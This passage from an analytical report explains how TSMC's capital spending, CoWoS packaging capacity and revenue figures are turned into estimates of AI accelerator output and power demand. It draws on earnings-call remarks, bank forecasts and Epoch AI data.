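*Specialty technologies* are processes for making products such as image sensors and power-management chips, mostly on older nodes. *Masks* are the patterned plates machines use to print circuits onto a wafer.

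The split gives little information about CoWoS, because TSMC does not separate packaging from the other items and could double its packaging spending without leaving the 10 to 20% range. Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked in July for a separate packaging figure. Wei said that TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is, and that testing machines had recently been in short supply. Packaging's share of the budget used to be about 10% or less, so it has probably grown, but nobody outside TSMC can say by how much.

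### From spending to output

Factories take so long to build that the 2026 budget will add little output before 2028. In April, Wei said that a finished factory takes another one to two years to reach full production.

A year's capex figure thus mostly indicates supply two to four years later. The lag is shorter for part of the money, since TSMC also buys machines for buildings it has already finished. For example, construction of its second Arizona factory was complete by January 2026, TSMC was installing equipment there in October, and production should begin in the third quarter of 2027.

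The production dates for individual factories are more informative than the budget. According to the October transcript, the additional N3 capacity will arrive as follows:

| N3 factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

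Because factories take time to reach full production, most of this capacity will be available in 2028 and 2029. This matches Wei's January estimate of when the gap might narrow. TSMC announced the additional Tainan factory only in October 2026, less than two years before its planned start, so it had probably already done some of the preparation.

N2 capacity is growing faster. TSMC expects to more than double the N2 family's annual capacity in 2027, although phones will use part of it. In July, Yu recalled a chart from a TSMC technology event that showed N2 capacity growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei said the figure was now higher. Capacity across all of TSMC's nodes has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박. TSMC plans to put most of its future additions into advanced nodes.

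### Getting more from existing factories

For 2026 and 2027, TSMC is relying mainly on two faster ways to increase supply. The first is getting more wafers out of the machines it already has. TSMC does not publish the size of this gain, but it probably accounts for part of the increase in the 2026 revenue forecast.

TSMC is also converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers. Neighbouring nodes share many of the same machines, so TSMC can convert equipment and move work between N7, N5 and N3. Conversion is much quicker than building a factory, but every machine converted to N3 reduces N5 output. Conversion therefore helps AI customers who are switching to N3-based accelerators more than those who still need N5.

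Floor space is another constraint. TSMC is closing two old factories that process smaller wafers and will use the space to support its advanced nodes. In October, Wei said TSMC was in talks about using capacity at Terafab, the chip factory project backed by Elon Musk, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory. If the talks succeed, TSMC's output could grow by more than expected from its own capex.

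### Why capex overstates new capacity

A 52% rise in capex buys less than 52% more new capacity than the year before, because equipment prices have also risen. When Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked in July why the budget had gone up, Wei said the main reason was growing demand and the second was inflation in equipment prices. He did not say how much of the $8 billion increase was due to inflation.

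Newer nodes also cost more to build. In January, Huang said that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs "substantially" more for N2 than for N3, and that A14 will cost more still. Building factories outside Taiwan raises costs further. TSMC has not published a figure for the combined increase, but if, for illustration, each unit of capacity cost 20% more than in 2025, the 52% increase in spending would buy only about 26% more capacity.

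Wafer capacity is an imperfect measure of computing power. Because N2 improves on N3 in density and power use, the same number of wafers can support more AI computing. This partly offsets TSMC's higher costs, but only once AI accelerators move to N2. Until then, N3 capacity matters more for AI, but TSMC does not disclose how much of its capex goes to each node.

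## How do analysts turn the calls into estimates of AI compute?

TSMC reports dollars and percentages, but AI forecasters want to know how many accelerators there will be, how much computing they can do and how much electricity they will need. Analysts work this out by counting the packages TSMC's CoWoS lines can produce, dividing its AI revenue by its revenue per accelerator, or estimating how much factory capacity its capex will buy. All three methods need figures that TSMC does not publish.

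### The packaging route

Nearly all high-end accelerators go through CoWoS, so its capacity limits how many can be made:

*accelerators per year = CoWoS wafers per month × 12 × product's share × packages per wafer × yield*

The wafers in this formula carry the connecting layers, not the processors' own circuits. Yield is the share of packages that work.

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in 2026 are one example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, collects industry estimates of CoWoS capacity in the *Methodology* for its dataset. These estimates range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and from 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026, or about 85,000 on average over the year. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia used 58.5% of capacity in 2025. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) gives Blackwell's share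 of Nvidia's output.

The number of packages that fit on a wafer depends on their size. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a dismantled B200, which has eight memory stacks and two processors close to the largest printable size. Each processor measures about 26 by 33 millimetres, and Epoch AI uses 11 by 11 millimetres for each memory stack. With four stacks on each side, the assembly measures about 52 by 55 millimetres, and 16 fit on a wafer in a regular grid.

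| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers in 2026 | 85,000 a month | 1.02 million |
| Nvidia's share | 58.5% | 597,000 |
| Blackwell's share of Nvidia's wafers | 70% | 418,000 |
| Packages per wafer | 16 | 6.7 million |
| Yield | 90% | 6.0 million GPUs |
| Power per GPU | 1.4 kW | 8.4 GW |

The assumed yield is a little below the 95 to 99% that Epoch AI uses for a simpler version of CoWoS. The power figure is Nvidia's maximum rating for the B300, the main Blackwell model. CPUs, network equipment and cooling need additional power. If they add 50%, for illustration, the data centres would need about 12.6 gigawatts.

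The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the total computing power of the world's AI chips in January 2026, measured in units of Nvidia's older H100. Each Blackwell GPU has the computing power of a little over two H100s, so one year's output of six million GPUs would nearly double that total.

The result depends heavily on packages per wafer. Three extra millimetres in each direction would leave room for 14 at most.

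| Packages per wafer | GPUs per year | Power of the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.0 million | 8.4 GW |
| 14 | 5.3 million | 7.4 GW |
| 12 | 4.5 million | 6.3 GW |
| 8 | 3.0 million | 4.2 GW |

The last column assumes that the GPU stays the same, but larger packages usually hold more powerful chips. 3DTested's *Nvidia's unannounced R100 AI GPUs reportedly coming in late 2025* cites an early report by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo that the package of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, would be about four times the largest printable area, compared with 3.3 times for Blackwell. About 12 packages of that size fit on a wafer. Wccftech gives planned power ratings of 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts. The wafers in the example would yield 4.5 million Rubin GPUs instead of 6.0 million Blackwells, but the Rubins would draw 8.1 to 10.4 gigawatts. An analyst who counted only chips would see a fall of a quarter, even though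 power use had stayed level or risen.

TSMC is developing a much larger package, 14 times the size of the printable area. Tom's Hardware reports that it will hold 24 stacked processors and 24 memory stacks and is due before the end of the decade. Only two or three of these packages would fit on a round wafer.

### Outside estimates of CoWoS capacity

Two estimates of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers for 2026 are fairly close to the 597,000 in the example. KeyBanc expected 650,000, according to *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*, and UBS put demand at 678,000, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. The trade publication DigiTimes reported a higher figure, bookings of 800,000 to 850,000, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*.

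The higher figure makes sense if TSMC has more capacity than Epoch AI's sources assumed. According to 许 in *高盛上调台积电2028年资本开支至980亿美元，AI扩产周期拉长到2032年后*, Goldman Sachs estimated in October 2026 that total CoWoS capacity was 675,000 wafers in 2025 and would be 2.73 million in 2027 and 3.48 million in 2028. A constant growth rate from 2025 to 2027 would put 2026 capacity at about 1.36 million wafers, a third more than in the example, and Blackwell output at 8.0 million. Uncertainty about capacity therefore affects the estimate more than the difference between 14 and 16 packages per wafer.

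Forecasts from different dates are hard to combine. KeyBanc expected Nvidia to have 840,000 wafers in 2027, only 31% of Goldman's TSMC total for that year. Nvidia could lose that much share to custom chips, but KeyBanc more likely assumed a lower TSMC total than Goldman did.

Epoch AI checks capacity estimates by working backwards from the number of accelerators that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold. Its *AI Chip Sales* database estimates those sales from company revenue, prices and media reports. Epoch AI adds chips held in stock, calculates how many wafers all these chips needed about eight weeks before sale, and compares the total with TSMC's estimated capacity. If the chips had needed far more wafers than TSMC could package, at least one estimate would be wrong.

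For 2025, the four designers' chips account for about 87% of CoWoS capacity, and Nvidia's chips account for 377,000 wafers. Another Epoch AI analysis, which assumes different production times, puts the share above 90%. JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. The estimates for Google in 2025 differ more, at 96,000 from JPMorgan and 81,000 from Epoch AI, perhaps because JPMorgan counts all of Broadcom's wafers, and Broadcom also works for other chip designers.

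The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 84% in the fourth, when they were using 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. By then, memory probably limited output more than packaging did, and an estimate based on packaging capacity would have counted too many accelerators. According to Wei, packaging was limiting customers again by July 2026.

Outside forecasts of CoWoS have often been too low. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* reported a DigiTimes forecast of around 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's sources later put the figure at 35,000 to 40,000. In June 2025, DigiTimes forecast 1.3 million wafers of CoWoS and similar packaging worldwide for 2026 and thought a shortage unlikely, partly because of US export restrictions, but it misjudged demand more than supply.

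Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* assumed that GPU production would grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with packaging and memory. Growth has since been near the top of that range. Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers doubled in 2025, and TSMC's year-end capacity rose by almost 90%. Goldman forecasts that capacity will keep doubling until 2027 and then grow 27% in 2028.

### The revenue route

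The second method divides TSMC's AI accelerator revenue by its revenue per accelerator. Based on the official share of revenue, AI accelerators brought in about $22 billion in 2025. Analysts have to calculate the revenue per accelerator from estimated prices.

For a Blackwell GPU, Epoch AI uses prices of $18,500 for a wafer of processors and $17,000 for a CoWoS wafer. A processor wafer holds about 60 processors, and each GPU uses two. If 70% of the processors work, the wafer supplies 21 GPUs, at about $880 per GPU. Packaging costs about $1,180 per working GPU, assuming 16 packages per wafer and a 90% yield, as before. Failed packages also ruin the processors inside them, which adds roughly $100 per working GPU. TSMC therefore earns about $2,160 per GPU, and $22 billion corresponds to about 10 million GPUs.

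This figure is the equivalent in Blackwell-sized GPUs, not the number of accelerators made in 2025, because many of those were smaller or older than Blackwell. The packaging-based estimate for the same year is 9.3 million. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, since both use the same number of packages per wafer and the same yield.

A third, much lower figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the four designers' chips used $7.0 billion of processor wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS in 2025, or $15.3 billion in total. That would pay for only 7 million Blackwell-sized GPUs. Other designers' chips and memory controllers could explain part of the $7 billion gap with TSMC's own figure, and TSMC may also charge more than Epoch AI assumes.

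Price increases cause a more persistent error. If TSMC raises prices by 10% and an analyst keeps using the old prices, the estimate will show 10% more accelerators even though output hasn't changed. Epoch AI, for example, used a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer to convert TSMC's N3 revenue into wafer counts. Its counts for 2025 were 4 to 13% above those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI names higher actual prices as a possible reason. TrendForce reports that Morgan Stanley expects TSMC to raise advanced wafer prices by another 5 to 10% in 2027, while Goldman assumes a low- to mid-single-digit increase.

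Banks also use revenue models to forecast. Wccftech's *TSMC’s Revenue Could Sit At $160 Billion Soon, Says Analyst* describes one by Needham, which expected AI revenue of $26 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in 2026, within total revenue of $114 billion and $130 billion. In 2025, AI revenue was about $4 billion lower than Needham expected, but total revenue was $8 billion higher. TSMC now expects total revenue of about $176 billion for 2026, about $46 billion more than Needham forecast.

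When Bruce Lu asked in January 2026 how many tokens and gigawatts TSMC's accelerator forecast would support, Wei gave no figures and, according to TSMC's transcript, was more interested in how much money TSMC could make from a gigawatt. With the inputs above, a gigawatt of Blackwell GPUs is about 714,000 chips and earns TSMC roughly $1.5 billion.

The number of tokens is harder to estimate because it depends partly on chip performance, which Wei said had almost doubled or tripled with each step from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin. It also depends on the size of the AI models and how efficiently their developers run them, and analysts can't get either from TSMC's figures.

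### The spending route

The third method gives the longest-range estimates. Analysts forecast TSMC's capex, take the part meant for advanced nodes, and divide it by the cost of capacity for 1,000 wafers a month. They then allow two to three years for construction.

TSMC doesn't publish the cost of adding capacity, but Goldman's forecasts allow a rough calculation. The bank expects N3 capacity to grow from 200,000 to 220,000 wafers a month during 2028, and N2 capacity from 140,000 to 200,000. Goldman puts TSMC's 2026 budget at $64 billion, and 70 to 80% of it goes to advanced nodes. If that spending pays for the 2028 growth, each additional 1,000 wafers a month costs $560 to $640 million. That much capacity could supply the processors for about 250,000 two-processor GPUs a year, if die size and yield match Blackwell's. Analysts then have to guess how many wafers go to AI rather than phones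 and other products. Epoch AI estimated that AI chips from the four designers used only about 10% of advanced wafers in 2025.

Higher capex doesn't always mean more wafers. In October, Goldman raised its capex forecasts for 2027 and 2028 by a combined $23 billion but left its N3 and N2 capacity forecasts unchanged. It attributed the increase to more expensive equipment and early spending on a possible Texas factory, which it does not expect to start volume production until after 2032. An analyst who converted the new capex forecasts into capacity using a fixed cost per wafer would have added capacity that Goldman did not expect.

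Bank of America uses an earlier signal, the budgets that TSMC's board approves before the company orders equipment. Approvals for the first three quarters of 2026 were 99% higher than a year earlier, according to *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元* (謝, 2026). The share for buildings and cleanrooms had fallen to 35% over twelve months, from an average of 47% in 2024 and 2025. More of the money was going to machines, which suggests that some of the new capacity was nearing production.

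Forecasts of TSMC's 2027 capex rose quickly during 2026:

| Date | Forecaster | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Goldman Sachs | $54bn |
| January | Fubon and Morgan Stanley | Above $55bn |
| August | Bank of America | $78bn, possibly $80–85bn |
| October | Goldman Sachs | $85bn |
| October | UBS | $90bn |
| October | Deutsche Bank | $84bn |
| October | Bloomberg average | $75bn |
| November | Bank of America | $83bn, possibly $80–90bn |

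The January figures come from Stock News' *Goldman Sachs Raises Taiwan Semiconductor (TSM.US) Profit Forecast* and TrendForce (2026). 张 gives Goldman's and UBS's October forecasts, along with the Bloomberg average, which may include forecasts that some banks had not yet updated. By November the market average was about $80 billion, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*.

Goldman's forecast for 2027 rose 57% in nine months. Its combined forecast for 2026 to 2028 rose from more than $150 billion in January to $247 billion in October. These forecasts largely followed TSMC's announcements, so they add little independent evidence about demand. 金融界's *德银点评台积电(TSM.US)财报* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bank based part of its case for large capex increases in 2027 and 2028 on a single remark by Wei about not leaving business to others.

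### What the estimates miss

All three routes estimate supply, not demand. If demand is 30 to 50% above supply, the range Robert Sanders put to Wei in July 2026, customers in the Blackwell example would want 7.8 to 9.0 million GPUs instead of 6.0 million. Wei did not confirm the range, so the gap could exceed 50%. Sanders said analysts thought TSMC could close a 30 to 50% gap in three or four years.

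Some chips that TSMC has made are not in use. US export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20 GPUs in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Reuters reported another 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. These chips had used wafers, packaging and memory without adding to data centres' computing power.

Some chips may be finished late. KeyBanc cut its forecast for Rubin from 2 million GPUs to 1.5 million because of delays to the new HBM4 memory, though it still expected Nvidia's CoWoS supply to grow 76% in 2026. Finished accelerators can then sit idle for lack of servers, buildings or electricity. Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data* recommends following these later stages by comparing the monthly sales of companies along the supply chain, including the server maker Hon Hai.

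Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales includes two Chinese designers, Cambricon and Huawei, and TSMC's figures leave out Huawei's AI chips. Epoch's totals therefore cover more of the world than an estimate based on TSMC alone. Counts based on CoWoS will also miss a growing number of other chips. For example, SemiAnalysis expects Google to use Intel's EMIB-T packaging for its TPU v9 accelerator. If TSMC makes the processors, they will count toward its wafer revenue but not toward estimates of its CoWoS output.
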